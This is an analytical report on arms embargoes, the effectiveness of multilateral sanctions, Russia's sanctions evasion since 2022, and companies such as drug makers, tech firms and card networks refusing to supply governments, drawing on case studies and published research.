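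Iran was not under a UN embargo, but in 1983 the United States began Operation Staunch, a diplomatic campaign to persuade other governments not to sell Iran weapons. The campaign had some success with Western governments, but China and North Korea supplied fighters, artillery and missiles, and Libya and Syria also helped. Israel sold Iran arms and parts for its American equipment because it considered Iraq the greater threat. Private dealers offered much of the rest. In 1985 American investigators broke up a ring that had been stealing F-14 parts from the US Navy and sending them to Iran.

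The United States then broke its own restriction. In 1985 and 1986, Reagan administration officials secretly arranged for Iran to receive about 2,000 anti-tank missiles and parts for anti-aircraft missiles, some of them through Israel. They hoped Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. Iran paid $10 million for one batch of 1,000 missiles that had cost the American intermediaries $3.7 million. The affair became public in November 1986 and damaged Washington's case for asking other governments not to arm Iran.

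Iran therefore kept its army supplied for eight years, but its air force declined. By the mid-1980s, outside observers estimated that it could fly about 100 combat aircraft or fewer. The lack of spare parts explains only some of the decline, because Iran had also lost aircraft in battle, purged experienced officers and sent home the American technicians who had maintained its fleet. Chinese fighters replaced some of these aircraft, but they were much less advanced than the F-14.

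The shortage also gave Iran a reason to learn to make parts itself. It kept some F-14s flying for more than 40 years by using smuggled components, home-made substitutes and parts from grounded aircraft. During that time, however, other air forces replaced such aircraft with better ones.

### Turkey's drone cameras

Turkey's best-known military drone, the Bayraktar TB2, used a camera from a Canadian company, L3Harris Wescam, to find targets and guide weapons to them. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera while it investigated reports that Azerbaijan was using Turkish drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada found that Turkey had passed the technology to Azerbaijan, contrary to its assurances, and cancelled the export permits in April 2021.

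A month after the suspension, the drone's maker, Baykar, tested a TB2 with a camera from the Turkish company Aselsan. The new camera was reportedly heavier than the Canadian one, which would leave less capacity for fuel or weapons. Baykar went on to sell the drone to many more countries. The restriction may therefore have reduced the drone's performance somewhat, but it did not interrupt production for long.

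Turkey could not have developed such a camera in a month. Aselsan had been working on it for years, and Canada had already suspended exports in 2019, which showed Turkey that it might need one. Other countries also made similar cameras. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a target can do when it has no substitute in development, or when every capable supplier refuses to sell. Canada's threat to withhold the camera probably gave Turkey more reason to make its own, which it kept after Canada began to allow exports again in January 2024.

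### UN embargoes today

*UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath, 2024), a study for the German research institute SWP, examines eight current embargoes, focusing on those on Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. In recent years the Security Council has mostly added or widened exceptions that let government forces buy weapons to fight rebels. It lifted the remaining restrictions on the governments of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in December 2022, Somalia in December 2023 and the Central African Republic in July 2024.

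These exceptions create another route for diversion, because soldiers may sell the government's legally imported weapons or lose them to groups that the embargo still covers. Vorrath considers this risk high in countries at war. She also points to the growing use of drones and home-made bombs, many of whose parts are dual-use. Embargoes on conflict zones generally lack a detailed list of banned goods like the one for North Korea, so it's often unclear whether they cover such parts. Only a minority of UN members report what they have done to enforce the embargoes.

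South Sudan's government is still under a UN arms embargo, but the Security Council renewed it in May 2024 and May 2025 with only nine votes in favour each time, the minimum needed to pass a resolution.

Libya is the clearest recent case of states supplying complex weapons despite an embargo. Turkey backed the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, while Russia backed its rival in the east. According to the Africa Center, a research institute of the US Defense Department, the two countries supplied their respective sides with drones, transport aircraft, surface-to-air missiles, artillery and armoured vehicles. In 2021 UN experts called the embargo "totally ineffective". A government with its own ships and transport planes could deliver an air defence system and the people to operate it, which a private broker would have struggled to do.

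The embargo on Sudan covers only one region, Darfur. UN rules leave states free to arm the Sudanese army elsewhere, and since the civil war began in April 2023 the army has reportedly obtained drones from Iran and Turkey. Its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, has its main base in Darfur. In January 2024 UN experts said that accusations that the United Arab Emirates was supplying the group through eastern Chad were credible. The Emirates deny this. In 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported them. The Security Council renewed the embargo that September without extending it to the rest of the country.

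Embargoed governments can also supply each other. Fruchart and colleagues found that Yugoslavia sold Iraq parts for air defences and aircraft while both were under embargo, and that Libya armed embargoed groups in West Africa. More recently, North Korea has sent Russia ammunition and missiles, although UN resolutions forbid it to export arms.

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement to restore UN sanctions on Iran, including a ban on selling it tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. They are the two countries most able and willing to sell Iran modern fighter jets, which it has struggled to obtain since 1979.

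## Do sanctions hold better when more countries join?

A wider coalition usually makes sanctions more expensive for the target, but researchers have disagreed for decades about whether it also makes the target more likely to give in. That seems to depend largely on whether an international institution, such as the UN or a regional body, backs the coalition. If the sanctions are meant to deny the target a good, it also matters which countries stay outside the coalition. Most of Russia's former suppliers of advanced technology have stopped selling to it, but it has kept fighting since 2022 with Chinese components, Iranian-designed drones and North Korean shells.

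### Conflicting counts

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, some of them divided by goal or phase. It scores each from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning states got what they wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, so a case in which a state achieved its whole aim but sanctions played only a minor part would score 4 × 2 = 8 and count as a failure. On this definition, 34% succeeded.

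They also rated how much other countries cooperated with the main sanctioning state, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly). Cooperation averaged 2.1 in both successes and failures, but the pattern varied with the goal. Attempts to weaken a target's military, the category closest to denial, succeeded in 9 of 29 cases. Cooperation averaged 2.9 in those successes and 2.4 in the failures. But most of the successes also involved military force or the threat of it, so cooperation may not explain them. For modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, cooperation was lower in successes (1.5) than in failures (1.9).

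*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used a newer collection of 888 cases, known as TIES, and found that multilateral sanctions did succeed more often than unilateral ones. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) extended the collection and found the same pattern. But *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 possible causes of success in every combination, using 262,143 statistical models, and found that having several sanctioning states made no consistent difference. Only high costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably predicted success whatever else the model included.

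Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, had already found in an earlier version of the Hufbauer data that institutions were important.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | A score of at least 9 out of 16 | Same average cooperation in successes and failures |
| Drezner | 110 observations, 1914–1990 | Size of the target's concessions, from 0 to 4 | Cooperation reduces concessions without an institution and increases them with one |
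| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threatened or imposed, 1945–2005 | Target gives in partly or fully | 51% of multilateral and 31% of unilateral sanctions succeed |
| Bapat and colleagues | 842 threatened or imposed, 1971–2000 | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | No consistent effect from several senders; an institution helps |

### Why the counts disagree

The datasets cover different kinds of dispute. In the extended TIES data, 40% of cases never went beyond a threat and 48% concerned only trade. A tariff dispute is easier to settle than a demand to give up a weapons programme. Hufbauer and colleagues focused on prominent foreign policy disputes, and their cases lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 2.4 years in TIES.

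The TIES success rates also depend on how one treats missing outcomes. Morgan and colleagues had no final result for 388 of their 1,412 cases, because the dispute was continuing or they could not find out how it ended. Targets gave in at least partly in 37.5% of the cases with a known outcome, but in only 27% of all cases. The 51% and 31% rates are both above 27%, so they must exclude the cases with no final result. If many of those cases were multilateral failures, the true gap between the two rates is smaller.

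Whether coalitions appear to do better than single countries also depends on whether one looks at threats or at imposed sanctions. Weber and Schneider (2020), in *How Many Hands to Make Sanctions Work?*, compared the European Union with the United States from 1989 to 2015. Sanctions that the EU imposed succeeded more often than American ones, but American threats succeeded more often than European threats. Weber and Schneider argue that the EU finds it hard to agree on sanctions, so targets doubt its threats and some give in only after it acts, while American threats are more credible, so more of the targets willing to concede do so before sanctions are imposed.

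The number of demands may matter as well. A coalition with one demand can easily tell whether the target has met it. If there are several, members may rank them differently, and the target can offer each member enough to weaken its support for the rest. Bapat and Morgan found support for this explanation, as the advantage of acting together depended on how many issues were at stake and whether an institution was involved. Walentek (2019), in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, cautions that Bapat and Morgan had few cases of multilateral sanctions over several issues.

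### What an institution adds

Drezner considered three reasons why cooperation might fail to produce concessions: coalitions might form mainly in disputes where neither side will yield, their members might be able to agree only on an inflexible demand, or the coalitions might fall apart after forming. He found little evidence for the first two.

The third could happen because private traders smuggle or because governments change their minds. If smuggling were the main problem, wider cooperation without an institution should not have increased the target's losses, but it did. Across all the cases, the target's loss averaged about 1.0% of national income when no other country cooperated with the main sanctioning state and 3.6% when cooperation was significant. Drezner therefore blamed backsliding by governments. A target that expects the coalition to break up has a reason to hold out, even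 if the sanctions hurt.

His example is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union, which President Carter announced in January 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina said it would not take part. In April Argentina signed a five-year contract with the Soviets. Australia and Canada then increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

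An institution can make this kind of collapse less likely. It can compensate members who lose trade, as happened for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and its meetings reassure each government that the others are still taking part. A government can also cite the institution when exporters at home want to resume sales. Leaving would damage an institution that the government may value for other reasons, which adds to the penalty in the earlier model of refusal.

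The next table gives the combined effect of cooperation and institutional support on the size of concessions, calculated from Drezner's estimates. The numbers are on the scale of his statistical model, where a state acting alone is set to zero. A positive number means larger concessions are more likely.

| Cooperation from other countries | No institution | With an institution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 |
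| Minor | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Modest | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Significant | −1.8 | +0.5 |

Big coalitions do much better with an institution's support, but even then they do only modestly better than a country acting alone. The estimates in the right-hand column are also imprecise, because only about 24 cases had institutional support and only 10 had significant cooperation. The figures hold the cost to the target constant, although cooperation tends to raise it. Drezner's estimates suggest that allowing for this would remove only about a quarter of the disadvantage in the middle column.

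Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, also found that cooperation reduced success only when no international organisation took part. Institutions may matter less than this suggests, though, because governments may seek UN or regional backing mainly when they already agree.

Walentek argues that repeated contact helps because members can punish a defector by refusing to support its next sanction. Unlike selling to the target, this doesn't undo the current sanction. In his model, a state that joins a sanction loses c and gives the other members a benefit b. Cooperation can last if the chance w that the same states will need each other again is at least c/b. If a state loses 4 by joining and a partner gains 10, w must be at least 40%. In the TIES data, states were more likely to join multilateral sanctions if they had a record of keeping to sanctions, or had spent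 more years together in an organisation that coordinated them.

The evidence so far concerns concessions. The target's costs matter more for denial, and there is stronger evidence that wider coalitions raise them. Economic Policy's *The value of coalitions* summarises a simulation by Chowdhry, Hinz, Kamm and Wanner of the sanctions imposed on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Acting jointly increased Russia's loss by 12% compared with unilateral action. But the range of goods covered can matter more than the number of members. The coalition caused 57.8% of the loss it could have caused if every country had joined, and only 16.3% of the loss a complete embargo would have caused.

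Members also bore costs, but unequally. The same researchers estimated that compensating members for their losses from the sanctions on Russia would have taken $4.8 billion, according to the German science news service idw. The United States would have contributed the most.

### Who trades with a sanctioned government

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes two kinds of country that undermine sanctions. The first kind helps the target for political reasons and is prepared to lose money by it. Researchers often call such a government a "black knight". The Soviet Union supported Cuba in this way against the American embargo, and Venezuela later sent Cuba subsidised oil.

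Companies in other countries trade with the target because it pays well, and their governments let them. Early found that these countries were often allies of the United States. An ally usually trades freely with the sanctioning state and may expect that state to overlook a breach in return for bases or diplomatic support. The United Arab Emirates, an American security partner, became one of the main routes by which goods reached Iran.

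Political support for a sanctioned country lasts only while the helper can afford it and still wants to give it. Cuba lost its Soviet aid when the Soviet Union collapsed. Trade for profit, by contrast, can continue as long as the premium the target pays covers the risk. But a company with customers in the United States can lose far more from American penalties than it earns from the target, while a government already under heavy sanctions has little more to lose from them.

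The Hufbauer data fit the view that outside help to the target matters. Targets received it in 23% of the failures and 11% of the successes. Cases with a "black knight", a government that helps the target, lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest. Hufbauer and colleagues note that a long dispute also gives a helper more time to appear, so in some of the failures the length of the dispute may have led to the help. Drury found that attempts to undermine sanctions succeeded only when the target had originally depended on the sanctioning state for its imports. This may be because targets that already had other suppliers needed less help.

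### Russia's imports since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of advanced technology to Russia. The UN imposed no sanctions, because Russia can veto them in the Security Council. The EU supplied some of the institutional support that Drezner describes. Its members have to renew the main economic sanctions unanimously every six months, and up to the end of 2025 they always did. They kept the coalition together partly through exemptions, such as the one that let Hungary keep buying Russian oil by pipeline.

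Russia's chip imports dropped sharply in the spring of 2022 but recovered later that year. According to customs data, they totaled about $2.5 billion in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. The KSE Institute in Kyiv estimated that imports of a wider group of goods Russia needs on the battlefield were $8.8 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the invasion.

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimated a fall of more than half, which suggests a much larger effect. They used sellers' statistics, which can miss unreported trade. The earlier estimate used records of goods entering Russia, which depend on accurate declarations. The size of the true fall is uncertain, but both sources show that a substantial supply continued.

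Much of the early recovery came through third countries. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped after the invasion, especially in goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. The increase made up for only a small part of the lost direct trade. Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates were also important intermediaries. Turkey belongs to NATO, so Early's point about allies applies here.

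China became the main source. In 2024 American officials said it supplied about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics and 70% of its machine tools. Its total exports to Russia fell by about 10% in 2025, to roughly $103 billion, but a slump in car sales explains much of the drop, so it is poor evidence of a tighter restriction. The roughly fourfold price that Russia pays for Chinese machine tools is more informative.

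### Turning a mark-up into a cost

The price premium and the fall in volume together give a rough measure of how much a restriction hurts the target. Suppose a government used to buy 1 million components a year at $100 each. After a restriction, it buys 600,000 at $150 each, a 50% premium. Its spending falls from $100 million to $90 million, so trade statistics by value show a drop of only 10%, even though it gets 40% fewer components.

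The government pays $50 more for each of the 600,000 components it still buys, which adds up to $30 million a year. It also loses the benefit of the 400,000 it no longer buys. It was willing to buy those at $100 but not at $150, so each was worth up to $50 more to it than the old price, and going without them costs it up to $20 million. In total, the restriction costs the government between $30 million and $50 million a year, even though it spends $10 million less on components.

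By the same arithmetic, if Russia paid 30% more on average in 2023, a 10% fall in the value of its imports would mean it received about 31% fewer goods (0.9 / 1.3 ≈ 0.69). The 30% is an assumption, but it is compatible with Risinger and Hilgenstock's estimates of the average premium over the world price.

The method assumes that the government could have bought more at the higher price. If sellers had no more to offer, the loss could be much greater, since one missing chip can hold up an expensive missile. The method also attributes the whole mark-up to the restriction and none to the war.

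### Secondary sanctions on banks and traders

In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's defence industry. In June 2024 the US Treasury widened the threat to cover dealings with almost any Russian company or person already under its main sanctions. Losing access to the dollar system would cost a bank far more than it could earn from Russian customers.

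Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying or refusing payments, even for ordinary goods. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's monthly exports of war-critical goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to about $300 million in March 2024. Shipments of such goods from Hong Kong were 28% lower in the first five months of 2024 than a year earlier.

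The timing suggests that the threat worked, though December 2023 was a peak, so some decline was likely anyway. Trade in the goods continued, but Russian importers paid commissions to intermediaries and waited weeks for transfers. These commissions and delays added to Russia's costs, and the unit prices in customs data may not include all of the increase. The episode supports the distinction between profit and politics, because the United States changed the behaviour of Chinese and Turkish banks without persuading either government to join the sanctions.

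Other countries have found such threats harder to use. In July 2025 the EU put two small Chinese banks on its sanctions list, and in August China retaliated against two banks in Lithuania. *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* (Peez 2026) describes a steep decline in cooperation with Washington under the second Trump administration. It adds that potential targets are moving away from the dollar, which gives the United States much of its leverage over banks. Having two separate sets of rules also makes enforcement harder. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, list the difficulty of coordinating sanctions across jurisdictions among the factors that affect their success.

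### Weapons from Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea had less to fear from secondary sanctions because they were already under severe sanctions. Iran began sending Russia Shahed attack drones in 2022. It then sold Russia the means to make them, in a deal for 6,000 drones worth about $1.75 billion, according to leaked documents. By 2025 a Russian factory in Tatarstan was doing most of the production. Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 long-range drones and decoys launched against the country that July. As with South Africa's howitzer, buying a foreign design led to domestic production. But the drones still contain foreign electronics, so restrictions on components can keep raising their cost.

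North Korea sent Russia finished weapons. A monitoring team set up by 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, reported in May 2025 that North Korea had delivered up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. In October 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence official gave a lower estimate of 6.5 million shells since 2023. Both estimates come from governments that oppose Russia, and they differ too much to establish a precise total.

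These purchases violate UN resolutions that Russia voted for. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of the North Korean sanctions, so the governments set up their own monitoring team. An institution cannot hold a coalition together if the target or its suppliers can disable that institution.

Neither seller fits neatly into one of Early's categories. Both wanted to help an opponent of the United States, but Russia also paid them in money, oil or military technology. The same Ukrainian official said that North Korea's shell deliveries had fallen by more than half in 2025 because its stocks were running low, and that further supplies would depend on how fast its factories could make new shells.

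## What happens when companies, not states, refuse to supply a government?

Companies sometimes refuse to sell to a government even when the law allows the sale. The best-documented case concerns the drugs that American states use to execute prisoners. By 2016 every approved maker of these drugs opposed that use, and several states went more than ten years without an execution. But states determined to carry out executions usually found the drugs, often at a much higher price, or adopted another method. Refusals over facial recognition, military AI, cloud storage and payment cards involved only a few companies, and the buyers mostly had substitutes available.

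### How prisons lost their usual drugs

Until 2010 most US states with the death penalty used three injections: an anaesthetic called sodium thiopental, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Thiopental had a single American manufacturer, Hospira, and 34 of the 35 states that used lethal injection relied on it, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

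Hospira had temporarily stopped producing thiopental and planned to restart at a plant in Italy. The Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011) reported that the Italian authorities wanted proof that the drug would never be used in executions. Hospira sold through wholesalers and could not guarantee that, so it gave up the drug in January 2011. It had said that it did not condone the use of thiopental in executions, but it had been willing to make the drug until the Italian government set this condition.

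Some states had already found substitutes during the shortage. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Update on Lethal Injection* (2011) records that Oklahoma had switched to pentobarbital, which vets use to put animals down, and that Nebraska had bought thiopental from India. Six states bought from Dream Pharma, a tiny company with an office behind a London driving school, according to the ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior*. Britain banned such sales in spring 2011.

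Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital, tried to block sales to prisons the same year. In December, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) began to require an export licence for pentobarbital, thiopental and similar anaesthetics. It did not ban exports, since the drugs also had medical uses. Exporters had objected to the use of their products in executions, and the European Commission wanted all of them to work under the same conditions. This made it hard for one European company to take over sales that another had refused.

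American law also restricted imports. In 2012 a federal court ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop admitting unapproved foreign thiopental, and in 2015 the agency detained shipments bound for Texas and Arizona.

Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced in May 2016 that it would sell seven drugs with a role in lethal injections only to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for executions. It would also monitor where the drugs went (Pfizer, 2016). *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reported that all 25 companies with FDA approval to make potential execution drugs had now declared their opposition to this use.

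Legal scholars disagree about who caused these refusals. *Death Penalty Drugs* (Gibson and Lain, 2015) attributes them mainly to European governments, which used private companies to spread their opposition to the death penalty. *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate* (Berger, 2020) gives more weight to drug companies, investors, doctors and regulators, who mostly acted separately and for their own reasons, with some avoiding working together. Hospira's exit fits the first account, but Pfizer's restrictions fit the second better because it was an American company limiting sales in its own country.

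If Berger is right, 25 companies reached the same position without an agreement. In the earlier model of refusal, each company's profit from the sale (m) was tiny because prisons buy very little, while the damage to its reputation (s) could be large. So each company had reason to refuse, regardless of what the others did.

### How states found other supplies

Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, became an important alternative to the large manufacturers. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas followed in 2013. A typical dose is 5 grams, so if all 47 executions in 2025 had used the drug, they would have taken about 235 grams, not counting backup doses. Prisons could therefore get enough even if every large manufacturer refused to supply them.

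The pharmacies did not want publicity. In February 2014 a prisoner sued an Oklahoma pharmacy, which then agreed not to supply the drug for his execution in Missouri later that month. Missouri found another supplier and executed him on schedule. Many states passed laws that keep suppliers' names secret. These laws reduce s, because customers and campaigners need to know who a supplier is to punish it.

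South Carolina's experience suggests that at least one supplier was willing to sell execution drugs as long as its identity stayed secret. The state carried out no executions for more than a decade after May 2011, and its prison officials said they had made more than 1,300 contacts in their search for drugs. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, announced in September that it had pentobarbital, and resumed executions a year later.

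Prices also rose. When Texas switched to pentobarbital in 2011, the cost of the drugs for one execution rose from less than $100 to about $1,300. Arizona spent $1.5 million on pentobarbital in 2020, and Indiana's governor said in 2025 that his state had paid about $300,000 a dose. States could often afford even these prices, because a death penalty case can cost a state more than $1 million in legal and prison expenses.

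Several other states turned to midazolam, a sedative, and in 2014 an Arizona prisoner took almost two hours to die. Lain (2026) recounts in *Lethal Injection Then and Now* that Oklahoma injected a man with the wrong drug in 2015 and that Arkansas planned seven executions in 11 days in 2017 because its drugs were about to expire. Arkansas carried out four of them. The federal government bought pentobarbital from a supplier it did not name and executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021.

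States also prepared to carry out executions without drugs. The Associated Press' *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016) lists fallback laws that allowed the electric chair in Tennessee, firing squads in Utah and nitrogen gas in Oklahoma. Alabama became the first state to use nitrogen in January 2024. Three large gas companies refused to sell nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up most of the air and many other firms sell it. In March 2025 Louisiana used the gas for its first execution in 15 years. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes the gap to the lack of drugs.

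The alternatives to lethal injection have had their own difficulties. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge found Alabama's nitrogen procedure unconstitutional. Alabama appealed, but said it would use lethal injection to execute the prisoner who had brought the case, so it evidently expected to have the drugs. Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026, after spending almost $1 million on a new execution chamber. Lethal injection was still by far the most common method. By May 2026, states had executed eight people with nitrogen and, since 2011, three by firing squad.

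### How much did the shortage reduce executions?

The national figures in the table up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). The 2026 figure is the 39 executions counted in *Florida is set for its 21st execution this year* (Boone, 2026) plus Florida's execution on 1 December, reported in *Florida carries out 21st execution in a record-setting year for the state* (Fischer and Boone, 2026).

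| Year | United States | Florida | All other executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 1 | 45 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2 | 41 |
| 2012 | 43 | 3 | 40 |
| 2013 | 39 | 7 | 32 |
| 2014 | 35 | 8 | 27 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| 2016 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 2017 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| 2018 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| 2019 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| 2020 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 2021 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2022 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 2023 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 2024 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
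| 2025 | 47 | 19 | 28 |
| 2026 (to 1 December) | 40 | 21 | 19 |

US executions fell by 57% between 2010 and 2016, but the drug shortage can't explain all of that. Executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, and juries were imposing far fewer death sentences. Texas is a rough comparison, because it never had to halt executions for lack of drugs. Its executions fell from 17 in 2010 to 7 in 2016 (59%), while those in the rest of the country fell from 29 to 13 (55%). If the shortage had been the main cause, the decline should have been smaller in Texas.

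The comparison is crude, since Texas courts also delayed executions for unrelated reasons, and it could hide large effects in particular states. Berger cites a count of 12 states where problems with lethal injection had put executions on hold. But he also notes that some states kept executing people regularly, so it was still possible to get the drugs. Where the death penalty had only modest support, officials had little reason to search hard for them.

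Ohio's governor also feared that if the state diverted drugs to executions, manufacturers might stop selling it medicines for its other programmes. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. The cutoff he feared resembles the punishment across several markets that Ellison describes, except that here the suppliers could punish the buyer.

Courts seldom blocked a method of execution outright. The Supreme Court upheld states' lethal injection procedures in 2008, 2015 and 2019, and it denied every request to delay an execution in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). Its rulings on other questions had more effect. Florida's executions stopped for over a year after the Court struck down the state's sentencing law in 2016. The drug shortage also caused some court delays indirectly, because each new drug gave prisoners another procedure to challenge.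 The pandemic also contributed to the low number of executions in 2020 and 2021.

Politics explains most of the recent increase in executions. Florida's governor has complete discretion over execution dates, and executions there rose from 1 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 without any known change in the supply of drugs. Robin Maher, who directs the Death Penalty Information Center, told Axios that the national rise in 2025 reflected "the enthusiasm and the urging" of the Trump administration (*America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026). The increase has not spread evenly, since there were 28 executions outside Florida in 2025 and 19 in the first 11 months of 2026.

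It's also hard to say how much the restrictions made executions more painful. Lain reports that about a third of lethal injections in 2022 went wrong. She also cites a 2020 study that found acute fluid in the lungs in 84% of autopsies, but she argues that lethal injection always caused such suffering and that people didn't know. Many failures have nothing to do with the choice of drug. In May 2026, Tennessee called off an execution after an hour because staff could not place a line in a vein. In September, another Tennessee prisoner, Christa Pike, survived two doses of pentobarbital. Her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms (Miller and Mesa, 2026, *Map of States With Most Executions*).

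The refusals affected patients too. Thiopental was still a first-choice anaesthetic in many cases, and AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage* reported doctors' warnings that Hospira's exit could endanger surgical patients.

### Four refusals by technology and payment companies

Companies have refused governments for many other reasons, including employees' protests and war. The table compares the execution drugs with four shorter cases.

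| Case | Who refused | Who replaced them | Time to replace | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution drugs, from 2011 | All 25 approved makers by 2016 | Compounding pharmacies and unnamed suppliers | Months in Oklahoma, 12 years in South Carolina | Price, reliability of supply |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | Specialist vendors | None, as they were already selling | Little, apart from the loss of Amazon's tool |
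| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and others | By the end of 2019 | No known interruption |
| Israeli military intelligence, 2025 | Microsoft | Reportedly Amazon | Data moved within days | Not publicly known |
| Russian card payments, 2022 | Visa, Mastercard, American Express | Russia's own payment system | None at home | Payments abroad and to foreign websites |

The three facial recognition announcements came within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused sales to police for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology, which Congress had not done five years later.

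None of the three was a major supplier to the police. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already sold to them and did not join the refusal. Clearview, which built its database from photos it collected online, said in 2023 that American police had run almost a million searches on its system. The withdrawals may have strengthened the case for local bans on police use, but the police still had plenty of suppliers.

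Under Project Maven, the Pentagon used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract, which was due to expire the following March. This gave the Pentagon about nine months to find replacements. By late 2019 the data analysis company Palantir had reportedly taken over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic's Claude model in that system.

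In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, but continued other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets had reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's usage terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company found evidence that supported parts of the report. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centres before the services were cut off. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

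This refusal probably did little to limit the surveillance, since the unit could apparently move its recordings elsewhere. The case also shows how hard it is for a vendor to enforce usage terms. Microsoft said it had not looked at its customer's content, so it had to rely on journalists and its own business records for evidence.

Visa and Mastercard handled most card payments in Russia when they suspended operations there in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russians could still use their existing cards at home, because a state-owned company had processed all domestic card payments since 2015. Russia began building this system after both companies cut off several Russian banks under American sanctions in 2014, and it began issuing its own Mir cards in late 2015. The smaller refusal in 2014 gave Russia time to prepare, just as Canada's first suspension of drone camera exports gave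 Turkey time.

Russia could not replace the companies' foreign networks so easily. Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad, and few countries accepted Mir. Several Turkish banks dropped Mir in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned that they might face sanctions.

### What law and shareholders add

After leaving Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise less than seven years later, in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini models available to its staff. Only Google's own managers had to agree to the change. Under Europe's controls on execution drugs, by contrast, a company that changed its mind about supplying them would still need a licence. Those controls have been in place since 2011, and the EU carried them over into a new regulation in 2019.

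Law can also stop suppliers that are willing to sell. Clearview did not follow its larger rivals' example, but in 2022 it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's privacy law and agreed not to supply that state's police for five years. The Turkish banks were willing to use Mir until the US Treasury threatened them.

Shareholders have less power over competitors, but they can make a refusal harder to abandon. In 2014 the German fund manager DJE Kapital sold its stake in Mylan, an American drug maker, over the possible use of its products in executions. New York State's pension fund pressed Pfizer before its 2016 announcement. These investors had a fairly easy task because execution drugs brought in almost no revenue. Investors may be less willing to give up a large cloud or military contract, and they have little influence over privately owned suppliers such as Clearview or a local pharmacy.

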